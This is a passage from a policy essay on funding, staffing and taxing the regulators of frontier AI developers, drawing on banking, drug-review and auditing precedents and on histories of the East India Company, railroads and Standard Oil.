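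The British institute gets pre-release models and some knowledge of how developers build them, and a company that disliked its findings could withdraw both. Before August, the EU also depended on voluntary access. Pisonero Hernández mentioned in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that Anthropic offered the EU's cybersecurity agency access to its Mythos model. Anthropic could have declined to do so. Companies must now comply with access requests from the AI Office. The office can also interview employees during investigations, and it has opened a confidential channel for people who work for AI companies to report violations. This channel may be the most efficient source of information for a small agency, because insiders already know which documents matter.

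It is less clear what the AI Office can learn about a model that a company never releases. Its strongest sanction is to keep a model off the European market, which has little effect on a model that only the developer's own researchers use. Christoph also points out that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models, so the office can't simply hire outsiders to do it.

### Supervisors that use AI

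If AI can do much of a developer's work, it should also be able to do some of an examiner's. Tran and colleagues used language models to trace the sources in 2,664 public comments, which would have taken a team of clerks months. An agency could similarly use language models to check a developer's safety reports against the developer's internal records for contradictions.

AI can speed up only part of an examiner's work. Interviews, arguments with the company's lawyers and the final judgement take as long as before. If an examiner spends 60 percent of the working day reading and AI makes the reading ten times faster, the same work takes 46 percent of the time, so the examiner gets through a little more than twice as much. Meanwhile the developer can use AI to write longer reports at almost no cost, and the examiner would use some of the AI's capacity to read them.

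An agency that wants the best models has to get them from the companies it supervises. A developer could see the agency's questions, raise the price or cut off access, and it would be hard to rule out that its model was more lenient toward the developer. The new British AI Biosecurity Lab shows how fast this dependence can grow. HM Treasury put £100 million into the lab, while OpenAI and Anthropic promised up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The lab's job is to detect biological threats, not to regulate its donors, but the credits can be spent only with the company that issued them, and after a few years much of the lab's software and working habits will be built around those models.

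An agency can partly protect itself by using one company's model to check another's, or by running open-weight models on public computers. The open models lag the best closed ones by several months. That lag makes little difference for reading documents, but it is a serious handicap in finding the flaws of a new hacking model. AI probably helps agencies more with the paperwork that now overwhelms them than with testing the newest models, where the companies' lead is greatest.

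### Making the industry pay for its supervisors

A fee set as a share of revenue would keep pace with the industry, but a one-time increase in CAISSI's budget would not. A fee of 0.1 percent on Anthropic's revenue between January and September 2026 would have raised $33 million, more than three times CAISSI's allocation for the year.

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, already gets nearly all of its money from assessments on those banks and almost none from Congress. Larger banks pay more, but at a lower rate for each extra dollar of assets, which fits the economies of scale in supervision that Eisenbach and colleagues found. The assessments provide a steady income, and in recent years the office has spent more than $1 billion a year. A senator can't cut its budget to help a bank in his state.

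Whether regulators base their fees on profit, revenue or compute matters a lot for AI. The EU charges the largest online platforms a supervisory fee but caps it at 0.05 percent of worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. Under that rule, Anthropic would have owed no fee for the first half of 2026 because it made a net loss, however fast its revenue was growing. A fee based on revenue or compute would avoid this.

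A greater difficulty is that supervisors may go easy on the companies that pay them. Washington Mutual, a savings bank that failed in 2008, provided 12 to 15 percent of the income of its supervisor, the Office of Thrift Supervision. A Senate investigation found that examiners had recorded more than 500 serious deficiencies at the bank over five years, but that the office had done little to make the bank fix them. The office's director once called the bank's chief executive "my largest constituent". Congress abolished the office after the financial crisis.

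*Funding and Incentives of Regulators*, by Roni Kisin and Asaf Manela, found that banks that paid higher fees to their regulators received gentler supervision and took more risk. It separated the effect of fees from that of bank size by using the points where fee schedules change abruptly. *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), by Sumit Agarwal, David Lucca and colleagues, had more mixed results. State and federal examiners take turns supervising the same banks, and the federal examiners lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often. The paper attributed the states' leniency to concern for the local economy and, in part, thinner resources. It found no support for the idea that examiners were lenient in order to get jobs in banking.

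A levy on AI developers would depend even more on a few payers. With six companies, the largest might supply a third or half of the agency's money. But the worst problem at Washington Mutual was that a bank could change its supervisor by changing its type of licence, so an agency that was too strict could lose all the income from that bank. Developers could not do this if one national agency covered them all and the law fixed the rate. Paying the money into a common fund and letting the legislature set the agency's budget would also help, because fining a company, or even shrinking it, would then not reduce the examiners' funding.

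### Fees with a deadline attached

Drug regulation is one example of an industry helping to fund its regulator and getting something in return. In the early 1990s the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) often took about two years to decide on a new medicine. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, companies pay a fee with each application, now more than $4 million for a drug that needs clinical data, and the FDA promises to decide most applications within a set number of months. The FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps the agency's ordinary funding above a minimum. The law expires every five years, and before each renewal the agency negotiates its targets with the industry.

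The FDA hired hundreds of reviewers and cut its review times by roughly half within a decade. Political scientist Daniel Carpenter and colleagues concluded in 2003 that the extra staff explained the faster reviews, and that it made little difference whether drug company fees or taxes paid for the staff. Tomas Philipson, Ernst Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that earlier access to medicines saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, compared with at most about 56,000 lost to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe.

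The deadlines did more harm than the fees. Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn (2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely than others to need a severe warning or to leave the market for safety reasons. FDA staff disputed the data. In 2012 Carpenter and different colleagues studied the question again and found that approvals piled up just before deadlines and that these drugs later had more safety problems. Because the agency negotiates the deadlines with the companies that pay the fees, the industry influences how long officials have to review a drug, without asking for any particular drug to be approved.

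AI policy has already seen a similar dispute over review deadlines. A draft of Trump's June executive order gave the government 90 days to review a frontier model, but the version he signed after complaints from the industry gave it 30, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026). A month may be enough for examiners who already know the developer and have their tests ready, but a centre with $10 million and an acting director would likely approve most models on the developer's own evidence. If AI agencies do charge for reviews, the experience with drugs suggests using the fees to pay for more reviewers without committing to a deadline, or at least letting officials extend the deadline when they find a problem.

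### Auditors that the companies hire

The United States has for now chosen private auditors over a larger agency. On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord. Its terms cover internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed on some with the president's AI task force (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

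| Deadline | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety team, engage an outside auditor, and say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum standards of its own for those controls, and try to convene a committee of independent directors to check that it is complying |

The promises are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing anything. Oddly, the auditors arrive a month before the standards they would audit against, which each company writes for itself. The administration hasn't said how it will check that the companies comply. Emil Michael, who wrote the Pentagon's memo against Anthropic, is a vice-chair of the task force, so the company now has reason to stay on good terms with him.

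Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the audit clause a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells such audits and would gain from rules that kept out less qualified rivals, but the question is a good one. An auditor that depends on its client for next year's fee has a reason to go easy on that client. Arthur Andersen earned more from consulting for the energy company Enron in 2000 than from auditing it, and approved accounts that hid enormous debts. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of listed companies and made those companies pay for it.

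The best evidence on how to fix this comes from an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. The auditors tended to report readings just under the legal limit, regardless of the actual level. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan changed the rules for a random group drawn from 473 plants and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). The regulator assigned the auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common pool, and a second team repeated some of their measurements. Auditors in that group were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

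The accord's arrangement resembles Gujarat before the experiment, since each company hires its own auditor. The task force could ask the six companies to pay into a pool and accept whichever auditor it assigned, without waiting for Congress. Repeat measurements would be harder to arrange. A second team can retake a chimney reading with a probe, but rechecking a frontier model requires someone to decide what to measure, get access to the model, and know enough to notice what the first auditor missed. CAISSI is the obvious body to do this, but it would need several times its present budget to cover six companies.

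## Whether governments can tax concentrated AI profits

Testing six companies' models would cost the United States a tiny part of its budget, so Congress is choosing to give CAISSI little money. Over decades, though, a state can hire, investigate and prosecute only with the tax it collects. Taxes also leave companies less money to spend on influence. In Common Dreams' *If Not Taxed, Extreme Wealth From AI IPOs Will 'Enshrine Billionaire Insiders'* (2026), a campaigner warns that AI money will have "billions more to shape the rules meant to hold it accountable."

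In the runaway version of Zingales's circle of money and political power, each $100 million of rent brings in another $110 million. The 21 percent federal tax on company profits would leave $79 million of the original $100 million, which would bring in only $87 million, so the circle would level off. Any tax rate above about 9 percent would have this effect. The lobbying studies suggest that the real circle is much weaker, so a modest tax should be able to contain it if companies actually pay.

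### Tax offices have to come first

In *The Origins of State Capacity* (2009) and *Pillars of Prosperity* (2011), the economists Timothy Besley and Torsten Persson treat the ability to tax as something a government has to build. An income tax needs registers of employers, trained inspectors and courts that enforce bills. These cost money now and bring in revenue later, often under a different government.

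Suppose a ruling party could spend $10 million on a tax office that would bring in $30 million after the next election. If every party would spend the money on something they all value, such as defence, the office is worth building whoever wins. But if the winner will spend it all on its own supporters, and the ruling party has a 25 percent chance of winning, the office is worth only $7.5 million to that party, so the party won't build it. Besley and Persson therefore expect strong tax systems in countries that have faced wars, or whose constitutions stop winners from taking everything. Their comparisons across countries fit this, though these can't rule out other causes.

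Weinzierl (2025) points out in *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood* that governments invented the modern income tax and value added tax in response to big economic changes, sometimes late. To avoid being late with AI, a government would have to write the rules and hire people who can value a model licence before there were large AI rents to tax. Delay does more harm if the untaxed companies can lobby against the tax in the meantime.

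### Why a fast-growing developer can owe nothing

A hypothetical developer has revenue of 100. It spends 55 on computing, pays staff 20 in shares, and buys 30 of chips and other data-centre equipment. Since 2025, American companies have been able to deduct the cost of most such equipment in the year they buy it, but not the cost of the building that houses it. They can also deduct the value of employees' shares when the employees receive them. The next year, the developer buys only 10 of equipment and nothing else changes.

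| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 100 |
| Computing | −55 | −55 |
| Pay in shares | −20 | −20 |
| Equipment, deducted at once | −30 | −10 |
| Result for tax | −5 | 15 |
| Loss carried over from year 1 | | −5 |
| Taxable profit | 0 | 10 |
| Tax at 21 percent | 0 | 2.1 |

If the company had to spread the cost of its equipment evenly over five years, it would deduct 6 in the first year and 8 in the second, and pay about 7.6 in tax over the two years. The immediate deduction postpones about 5.5 of that tax until later, when the company has no deductions left. But a growing company can keep postponing the tax. If every figure had doubled in the second year, the company would have lost another 10. With these costs, it owes no tax as long as it spends at least a quarter of its revenue on equipment.

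If a company can deduct the full price of its chips immediately, a profit tax falls only on economic rent, the return above what investors require. Suppose a company with plenty of other profits buys $100 of chips. At a 21 percent tax rate, the deduction cuts its tax bill by $21, so the chips cost it $79. If they bring in $150 a year later, the company pays $31.50 in tax and keeps $118.50, a 50 percent return on its $79, the same as it would have made without any tax. The government has in effect bought 21 percent of the investment. If investors need a 10 percent return and the chips bring in only $110, the tax collects $23.10, just enough to repay the government's $21 with that same return.

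*Public Finance in the Age of AI* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026) explains that economists who want to tax rents often recommend a tax that lets companies deduct the full cost of investments immediately. Such a tax has to treat gains and losses alike, though, and it can't also let companies deduct interest. American law meets neither condition. A company without profits has to wait for the value of its deductions, and one that borrows to buy chips deducts both the chips and the interest. The government can then end up paying part of the normal cost of the investment, and Brookings' *The tax code already has an AI policy* argues that this encourages companies to build data centres with debt.

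Anthropic's results for the first nine months of 2026 closely resemble the first year of the example. Computing and infrastructure took about 57 percent of revenue, and the company made an operating loss of roughly $1.3 billion, so it probably owed little federal profit tax on that business. The $72.4 billion charge on its convertible notes won't shelter decades of future profits, because American companies generally can't deduct a loss caused by a rise in their own share price. Anthropic also rents most of its computing, so most of the immediate deductions for the data centres it uses go to the cloud companies that own them.

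Pay in shares is also taxed, because employees owe income tax on it. A deduction of 20 saves the company 4.2 in tax, while employees in the top federal bracket owe about 7.4, and those in California owe state tax as well. *California expected a tax bonanza from AI IPOs* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the state may get less than it hoped, because some employees had already paid tax on their shares when the shares were worth less, and others had sold early.

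Founders are harder to tax. Someone who holds $20 billion of shares owes no tax on their gain in value until they sell, and can borrow against them to pay for almost anything. If they die without selling, American law exempts that gain from income tax when their heirs sell. The biggest reported gifts to Leading the Future came from individuals, so a tax on company profits would have done little to reduce them.

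### What the large technology companies pay

The Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy (ITEP), a progressive think tank, compares the federal tax that companies report with their American profits. According to ITEP's *After Two Rounds of Trump Tax Cuts, Corporate America Paid Less*, 706 profitable companies paid 10.4 percent on $1.88 trillion of profits in 2025, the lowest rate in more than 40 years of such studies. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Tesla together paid 4.9 percent on $315 billion (Gardner 2026, *Four Big Tech Companies Avoid $51 Billion in Taxes*). Meta alone paid just over 3.5 percent.

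A 4.9 percent tax would not stop the runaway cycle, because a company would keep about $95 million of each $100 million of rent, and that $95 million would bring in $105 million.

The four companies that saved the most, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta, all build data centres, and together they received about a third of the tax breaks that ITEP had identified. ITEP's *Six Companies Reaped Record-Setting $83 Billion in Federal Tax Breaks Last Year* (2026) reports that Microsoft saved $18.7 billion compared with the full rate, while Nvidia, which sells the chips and buys far fewer of them, saved $6.8 billion. Nvidia's smaller saving is somewhat reassuring, since chip companies have the clearest rents in the industry. The 2025 tax rates are unusually low because a law that year let companies deduct research costs they had been spreading out since 2022. ITEP counts only the tax due now, so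 its figures don't distinguish postponed tax from tax that companies will never pay.

Still, the government is short of money now. *Tesla and 113 other companies paid no current federal income tax* (Rogelberg, 2026) reported that it collected $381 billion in corporate tax in the fiscal year to September 2026, about 15 percent less than the year before, although company profits had reached a record $4.7 trillion. AI spending is only one cause. *Corporate Tax Payments Plunge As AI Feasts on New Incentives* (Faler, 2026) adds that many companies had finished paying a one-off charge on old foreign profits, and that tariff refunds have muddled the figures.

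In 2022, Congress created a 15 percent minimum tax on the profits that very large companies report to their shareholders. Soon after the 2025 tax cuts, this tax looked set to take back $16 billion of what Meta saved from them, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump Meta Tax Giveaway $16 Billion Less Thanks to Biden-Era Law*. The Treasury then loosened the rules, and Meta told investors in April 2026 that this had saved it billions of dollars.

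*How Four Big Pro-Trump Tech Companies Avoided Taxes* (Wamhoff and Gardner, 2026) attributes part of the tax savings to the companies' public support for Trump. That link is hard to establish, because the deductions are open to every business and Republicans had wanted them for years. The loosened minimum tax is better evidence of weak political will, because officials chose to collect less from a tax that already worked.

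### Profits that move abroad

A developer can also report its profit in a country with lower taxes. Suppose an American developer's Irish subsidiary sells access to its models in Europe. The subsidiary takes in 40, spends 15 on running the models and pays its parent 5 for the right to use them, so Ireland can tax a profit of 20. If it paid its parent 20 instead, Ireland could tax only 5. The law requires this payment to match the price two unrelated companies would have agreed on, but nobody else sells a licence to the same model, so tax officials have little to compare it with.

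In *The Missing Profits of Nations* (2023), Thomas Tørsløv, Ludvig Wier and Gabriel Zucman estimated that multinationals moved 36 percent of the profits they made outside their home countries to tax havens in 2015, or more than $600 billion. They compared the profits and wages of foreign-owned companies in tax havens with those of local ones, and treated the foreign-owned companies' excess profit as coming from elsewhere. In Ireland, foreign-owned companies reported about $8 of profit for each dollar they paid in wages, many times what local companies did. Some of the excess may be real, since a multinational's Irish branch could be unusually productive, so the estimate may be somewhat too high.

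In 2021 more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum tax of 15 percent for companies with revenue of at least €750 million. If a French company reports $1 billion in profit in a tax haven with no corporate tax, France can collect the missing $150 million. The haven can instead collect the $150 million itself, and Ireland introduced a top-up tax of this kind in 2024. If neither acts, other countries where the company operates can collect the difference, a rule meant to keep countries from benefiting by staying out of the agreement.

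The United States stayed out of the global minimum tax, and in January 2026 the other countries accepted that. American groups are now exempt from the rules that let one country top up the tax on profits in another, although they still owe any top-up that a country charges on profits reported there. The United States applies its own minimum tax of about 12.6 to 14 percent to their foreign profits. That is close to the global rate of 15 percent, but the American rule averages taxes across countries. A developer that pays 30 percent in Germany can use the excess to offset the tax due on profits in a haven that charges nothing, and the United States may then collect nothing on either.

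Because the leading Western developers are American, their taxes now depend mostly on the US government. Other governments can still tax sales, since companies can shift profits abroad much more easily than customers. Several have put a tax of a few percent on the revenue of large digital companies, but such taxes also require political will. Canada withdrew its digital tax in June 2025, a day before the first payments were due, after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

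### If AI replaces the taxpayers

Governments get most of their money from people who work. In fiscal 2024, individual income and payroll taxes supplied about 84 percent of American federal revenue, and the corporate tax supplied about 11 percent. Most of the individual income tax comes from wages. AI could therefore weaken the state by reducing wage income, even if every developer paid its taxes in full.

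Korinek and Lockwood work out the most that a tax on wages could raise. Let s be the share of national income that goes to workers, and let ε measure how strongly people cut their hours when tax takes more of their pay. Holding the amount of capital fixed, the largest possible revenue, as a share of the economy, is

s / (1 + εs)

| Workers' share of income | Most a wage tax could raise, as a share of output | Tax rate needed |
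|---|---|---|
| Two-thirds | 50 percent | 75 percent |
| One-third | 29 percent | 86 percent |
| One-tenth | 10 percent | 95 percent |

The table assumes that ε is 0.5. All American taxes come to about 25 percent of output, so wage taxes could not fund a government of today's size once workers' share fell below about 29 percent. The shortfall would start much earlier, because no democracy is likely to tax wages at 86 percent. At a 30 percent rate, revenue would fall from 20 percent of output to 10 percent as workers' share halved. The government might still collect more dollars than before if output grew enough, but the companies' income would have grown faster.

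*AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (Bastani, Graetz and colleagues, 2026) examines a milder shift from wages to capital income in the European Union, where governments tax wages more heavily. If the tax rates are 40 percent on wages and 20 percent on capital income, and workers' share of income falls from 60 to 55 percent, revenue falls from 32 to 31 percent of the economy. If the economy also grows by 12 percent, the government collects more money than before, but richer voters also want more health care and education.

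In the main scenario, the economy grows by 12 percent, yet government deficits rise by nearly 1 percent of output. If governments held public services at their old level, deficits would instead fall by 1.5 percent of output. Services could grow by 7.3 percent without worsening the budget, but people would want them to grow by 11.3 percent. This would strain budgets but fall far short of a collapse. The result is worse when foreigners own the new capital, because their income escapes the consumption tax and possibly the tax on capital. Deficits then rise even if services stay the same. Countries that buy AI from American companies are likely to be in this position.

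Korinek and Lockwood would respond to a falling wage share mainly by taxing consumption, which also reaches people who live on investments. A consumption tax would have to add about 37.5 percent to prices to replace all current American taxes. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) notes that such taxes generally weigh more on the poor, but in its model they reduce inequality if the government returns the revenue in equal payments to everyone. Consumption taxes can fund a state well but do little to limit political influence, since billionaires pay no sales tax on gifts to super PACs.

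In the paper's most extreme scenario, AI systems or a few very rich owners hold almost all the capital and reinvest nearly everything it earns. There is little consumption to tax, so the government has to tax the capital itself. Taxing more now leaves less capital to grow, just as cutting more trees in a forest now leaves fewer to grow. In the paper's simplest model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, which the paper puts at about 4 percent. The tax would be easy to calculate, but the strongest reason to build the means of collection early is that the government would have to collect it from owners who by then held most of the country's wealth.

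### What taxes on rents have raised

Governments have taxed exceptional profits before, mostly during wars. Britain introduced an Excess Profits Duty in 1915 on profits above a company's pre-war level, and raised the rate to 80 percent in 1917. In 1918–19 the tax brought in £285 million, nearly a third of government revenue. The United States taxed excess profits at up to 95 percent during the Second World War.

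Wartime taxes on profits raised a great deal of money quickly, partly because voters would not accept war profits and partly because companies could hardly move their factories. But very high rates also make companies careless with money. At 80 percent, £100 of deductible spending costs the owners only £20, so a company has less reason to limit managers' pay or advertising. An AI developer taxed at that rate could pay enormous salaries, or fund university research that suits it, mostly at the public's expense. American law forbids companies to deduct lobbying and campaign spending, but that rule costs a company little while it owes no tax.

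A later American attempt did worse. In 1980 Congress put a "windfall profit tax" of up to 70 percent on the difference between the price of American oil and a base price. Forecasters expected it to raise $393 billion. Oil prices fell, and the tax had raised about $80 billion when Congress repealed it in 1988. A government that planned its budget around taxing trillion-dollar AI companies could overestimate its revenue in the same way.

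Norway has had the most success. Oil companies there pay the ordinary company tax of 22 percent and a special tax that brings the total to 78 percent. They keep drilling because the state also carries 78 percent of their costs. It lets them deduct investment at once under the special tax and pays them the tax value of their losses in cash. This meets Korinek and Lockwood's condition that gains and losses be treated alike. If a company spends 100 on a well and earns 150, it pays 22 of the cost and keeps 33 of the income, so its return is still 50 percent. In 2022, when gas prices were very high, the state took in nearly 1,300 billion kroner (about $130 billion) from petroleum, including the income from its own stakes. It saves the money in a fund that was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025.

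Unlike Norway's oil fields, a developer's models and researchers can leave the country that taxes them. Sharing AI developers' losses would also be very expensive. Faler cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI spending in the United States will approach $600 billion in 2026. If the government carried 78 percent of that, it would give up about $470 billion that year, more than it collected from the whole corporate tax, and would get the money back only if AI turned out to be profitable. Taxing profitable developers without sharing losses would be cheaper, but investors would build much less if they had to bear every loss and could keep only about a fifth of every gain.

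### The Windfall Clause, public shares and taxes on compute

In *34 Ways to Tax AI*, Ramzanali (2026) lists far more proposals than a legislature is likely to consider, and writes that if governments fail to tax AI, it won't be "for lack of options." Three ideas come up often and work quite differently.

The Windfall Clause, which Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed in 2020, is a promise rather than a tax. A developer would commit, while huge profits still seemed unlikely, to giving away part of them if they came. In one illustrative schedule, the company would give away 1 percent of any profit between 0.1 and 1 percent of world output, 20 percent of any profit between 1 and 10 percent of world output, and half of anything above that. If world output were $100 trillion, a company with a profit of $2 trillion would give away $209 billion.

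The idea's main attraction is that signing would cost very little at first. But nothing would fall due until profits passed $100 billion a year, more than Anthropic would make in 2030 if it met the investors' expectations described earlier. A company could gain a lot of influence before then. The bigger objection is that a company rich enough to owe the money would also be best able to fight the contract or choose recipients who served its interests. O'Keefe and colleagues wanted a legally binding clause for that reason, but a court would still have to enforce it against one of the most powerful companies in the world.

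Public ownership avoids most of the problems with profit taxes. A shareholder in the parent company owns part of its profits wherever the company reports them, and immediate deductions make the shares more valuable instead of reducing what the government receives. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a national fund that would receive half the shares of the big AI companies. At Anthropic's offer price, half the company would be worth about $750 billion. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* cites similar proposals for taxes that companies would pay in shares.

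Korinek and Lockwood favor public ownership of shares in AI companies because the shares would gain value just as AI was destroying revenue from taxes on wages. Buying the shares doesn't discourage investment. Taking them does little damage the first time, but investors will expect a second levy and hold back. For public oversight, the main objection is that officials would gain from whatever made the company more valuable, including weak rules. A regulator that ordered a developer to withdraw its best model could reduce the national fund's value by billions. Norway reduces this danger by keeping its fund almost entirely in foreign companies, but the country where the AI developers are based couldn't do that and still own shares in them. An independent fund with non-voting shares would help somewhat, but ministers who had promised voters a yearly payment from it would still want the share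 price to rise.

A tax on compute would raise money immediately. If the developer in the example paid 10 percent on its 55 of computing, it would owe 5.5 in its first year, when it owed no profit tax. Officials can also count chips and measure electricity much more easily than they can value a model licence. Senator Elizabeth Warren has proposed an excise tax on data centres. Taxing AI may also be justified for reasons other than revenue. In the model used in *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI* (2026), such a tax becomes worthwhile once office workers start to consider moving to manual jobs.

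The main objection is that this tax falls on costs, whether or not anyone earns a rent. A struggling follower would pay the same rate as the leader. In the competitive market that Goldstein and Salib describe, customers would end up paying most of the tax, and a weak rival might close, which would leave the leader with more market power. Data centres could also go to countries without the tax, where the home government could no longer inspect them. Korinek and Lockwood would instead tax the AI services that people buy for themselves, and would exempt businesses to avoid discouraging investment. That exemption would leave the coding agents and bank defences that customers pay the most for untaxed.

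## What happened when earlier companies grew powerful

In 1767 the British Parliament had to decide how to tax the East India Company, which had suddenly become very rich after it started collecting the taxes of Bengal, one of the wealthiest provinces in Asia. The British government was deep in war debt and wanted a share. Governments have since had similar struggles with American railroads and oil refiners, international oil companies, South Korean conglomerates and a Chinese payments firm. These struggles are the closest thing we have to evidence on how long a state takes to regain control of a company.

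### The East India Company

The East India Company, founded in 1600, had a monopoly on trade between England and Asia and, by the 1750s, an army in India. The army overthrew the ruler of Bengal in 1757, and on 12 August 1765 the Mughal emperor gave the company the right to collect the province's taxes. Robert Clive, who arranged the grant, predicted a profit of about £1.65 million a year, at a time when the company's annual exports from Asia were worth about £1 million. The profit over the next six years totaled about £4 million, or 40 percent of what Clive had predicted for that period, according to Robins (2012), in *The Corporation That Changed the World*.

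In Bengal the company had by then escaped oversight altogether. It was exempt from customs duties on its exports, and its employees illegally used the exemption for their private trade. Mir Kasim, whom the company had put on the throne in 1760, abolished internal customs duties for everyone, which made the exemption worthless. The company went to war with him and replaced him.

In Britain, the East India Company had to rely on political allies and loans. Rich former employees bought seats in Parliament, and the company had lent money to governments for more than a century, not always by choice. In 1641 Charles I made it hand over pepper worth £63,283, and it recovered only about half the value. Bogart (2017), in *The East Indian Monopoly and the Transition from Limited Access in England, 1600–1813*, blames such episodes on governments that were unstable and short of money. The company's privileges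 became safer by the mid-eighteenth century, as Britain got better at taxing and borrowing. Greater tax capacity therefore helped the company at first, because the government had less need to break its promises.

Parliament reacted quickly once news of the grant reached London in April 1766, eight months after it was made. The elder William Pitt became prime minister that summer. According to the Journal of the American Revolution's *The East India Company and Parliament's "Fateful Decision" of 1767* (2019), he had a letter from Clive promising £2 million a year from India, and he would rather have taxed that than the American colonies. In 1767 Parliament capped the company's dividend, and the company had to pay the government £400,000 a year.

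Ministers learned nothing from this bargain about what the company was doing in Bengal, and it gave them a reason to hope the profits would last. Investors hoped so too, and the shares rose from £165 when the news arrived to £276 at the end of 1768. Then war in southern India frightened investors, and in 1770 a famine in Bengal killed between 1 and 10 million people. By 1772 the company was asking for a rescue. Parliament lent it money the next year and in exchange made it recognise the state's ultimate authority over its Indian territories, as UK Parliament's *Parliament and the East India Company* explains.

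A bolder attempt failed in 1783, when the minister Charles James Fox proposed to transfer the government of British India from the East India Company to a board of commissioners. The Commons passed the bill, but George III let it be known that he would regard any lord who voted for it as an enemy. The Lords rejected it and the king dismissed the government. The company's money and allies then helped the younger William Pitt win the election of 1784, though the king's dislike of Fox probably mattered more. Pitt's India Act gave a government board final authority over the company's political and military decisions but let the directors keep their valuable right to appoint staff. Britain didn't fundamentally change this system until 1858, according to *The East India Company “Interest” and the English Government, 1783-4* (1937).

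The East India Company kept its monopoly on trade with India until 1813, and Bogart attributes the loss partly to luck. Manufacturers in northern England who wanted to trade with India themselves had gained influence. An assassin killed the prime minister, Spencer Perceval, in May 1812, and the election that followed left the company with few supporters in the governing party just as its charter came up for renewal. Customs revenue from Indian trade had also been falling, so the government had less revenue to lose. Kumagai (2008), in *The Lobbying Activities of Provincial Mercantile and Manufacturing Interests*, studies the campaigns that merchants and manufacturers outside London ran against renewing the charter in 1812–13 and again in 1829–33. After the second campaign, the company had to stop trading. It continued to govern India until the Crown took over after the great rebellion of 1857.

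### The railroads and Standard Oil

American railroads made their best profits in towns with only one line, and they often charged more for a short trip from such a town than for a longer trip between cities with several lines. They had also received about 130 million acres of federal land. In the Crédit Mobilier scandal, which broke in 1872, newspapers revealed that the builders of the Union Pacific had sold cheap shares to members of Congress. Many railroads also gave legislators free travel. The railroads could make rules themselves, too. On 18 November 1883 they divided the continent into time zones, which Congress didn't write into law until 1918. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (Angelo, 2026) draws a parallel between this episode and AI.

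Farmers got several states to regulate railroad rates in the 1870s, but in 1886 the Supreme Court ruled that a state couldn't set rates for journeys that crossed its border. The next year Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission, the first federal regulatory agency. It had hardly any power, because the courts reheard its cases from the beginning and decided in 1897 that it couldn't set rates. The railroads won 15 of the 16 commission cases that reached the Supreme Court by 1905. In 1892 Richard Olney, a railroad lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised one railroad president not to seek the commission's abolition, since its supervision was "almost entirely nominal" and calmed the public. Congress didn't let the commission set maximum rates until 1906.

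The railroads also helped John D. Rockefeller's Standard Oil grow by giving it secret discounts because it shipped so much oil. By 1880 it refined about 90 percent of American oil. In 1882 its owners placed their companies under nine trustees in a trust, which earned about $839 million by the end of 1906. Standard gave $250,000 to William McKinley's presidential campaign in 1896, and letters published in 1908 showed that it had been paying an Ohio senator.

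Ohio was the first to try to break up the Standard Oil trust. When its supreme court ordered Standard's Ohio company to leave the trust in 1892, Standard pretended to comply by selling 64 of its companies to 20 others that it kept, according to the ABA Journal. New Jersey had meanwhile changed its law to let one company own others, and in 1899 Standard put the whole business into a New Jersey company. Ohio's order was still valid, but the state had nobody left to enforce it against, because in a federal country a company can escape one state's reach by reorganizing in another.

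The federal government had banned monopolies in 1890 but had nobody to investigate them. In 1903 President Theodore Roosevelt asked Congress for a Bureau of Corporations with the power to demand company records. He told reporters that John D. Rockefeller of Standard Oil had been telegraphing senators to oppose it, and the bill soon passed. Ida Tarbell's history of Standard Oil, published in 1904, turned many readers against the company. In 1906 the bureau's first commissioner, James Garfield, reported that secret railroad rates were saving the company at least $750,000 a year, which helped Roosevelt get a stronger railroad law through the Senate. The Justice Department sued Standard Oil that year with a report of about 12,000 pages covering 40 years of conduct, according to the Supreme Court Historical Society's *Standard Oil Company v. United States (1911)*. A lower court ordered the company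 broken up in 1909, and the Supreme Court upheld the order on 15 May 1911.

By then Standard's share of refining had fallen below 70 percent, because of oil discoveries in Texas and new rivals. The Cato Institute's *Reappraising Standard Oil*, which takes the libertarian view that the case was a mistake, also says the break-up tripled Rockefeller's wealth. Standard's owners received shares in all the new companies, and those shares rose, partly because demand for petrol was growing. More than a decade later, Time's *Business* still described the companies as acting like one corporation. The ruling did little to reduce the owners' wealth, but it established that the federal government could break up the largest company in the country.

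Lamoreaux (2019) argues in *The Problem of Bigness* that Americans had always feared the political dangers of very large companies as well as worrying about their prices, and that policymakers had to protect society from those dangers without punishing companies that had grown by innovating. Regulators of AI developers now face the same difficulty.

### The oil companies and the producer states

By 1950 seven Western companies controlled most of the oil outside North America and the Soviet Union. They held concessions, long contracts that gave them the sole right to find and sell a country's oil in return for a modest royalty. Britain's Anglo-Iranian Oil Company, later BP, made about £250 million in profit between 1945 and 1950, while Iran received about £90 million, according to Daniel Yergin's history *The Prize* (1991). The only state strong enough to restrain the company was Britain,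 whose government owned 51 percent of it.

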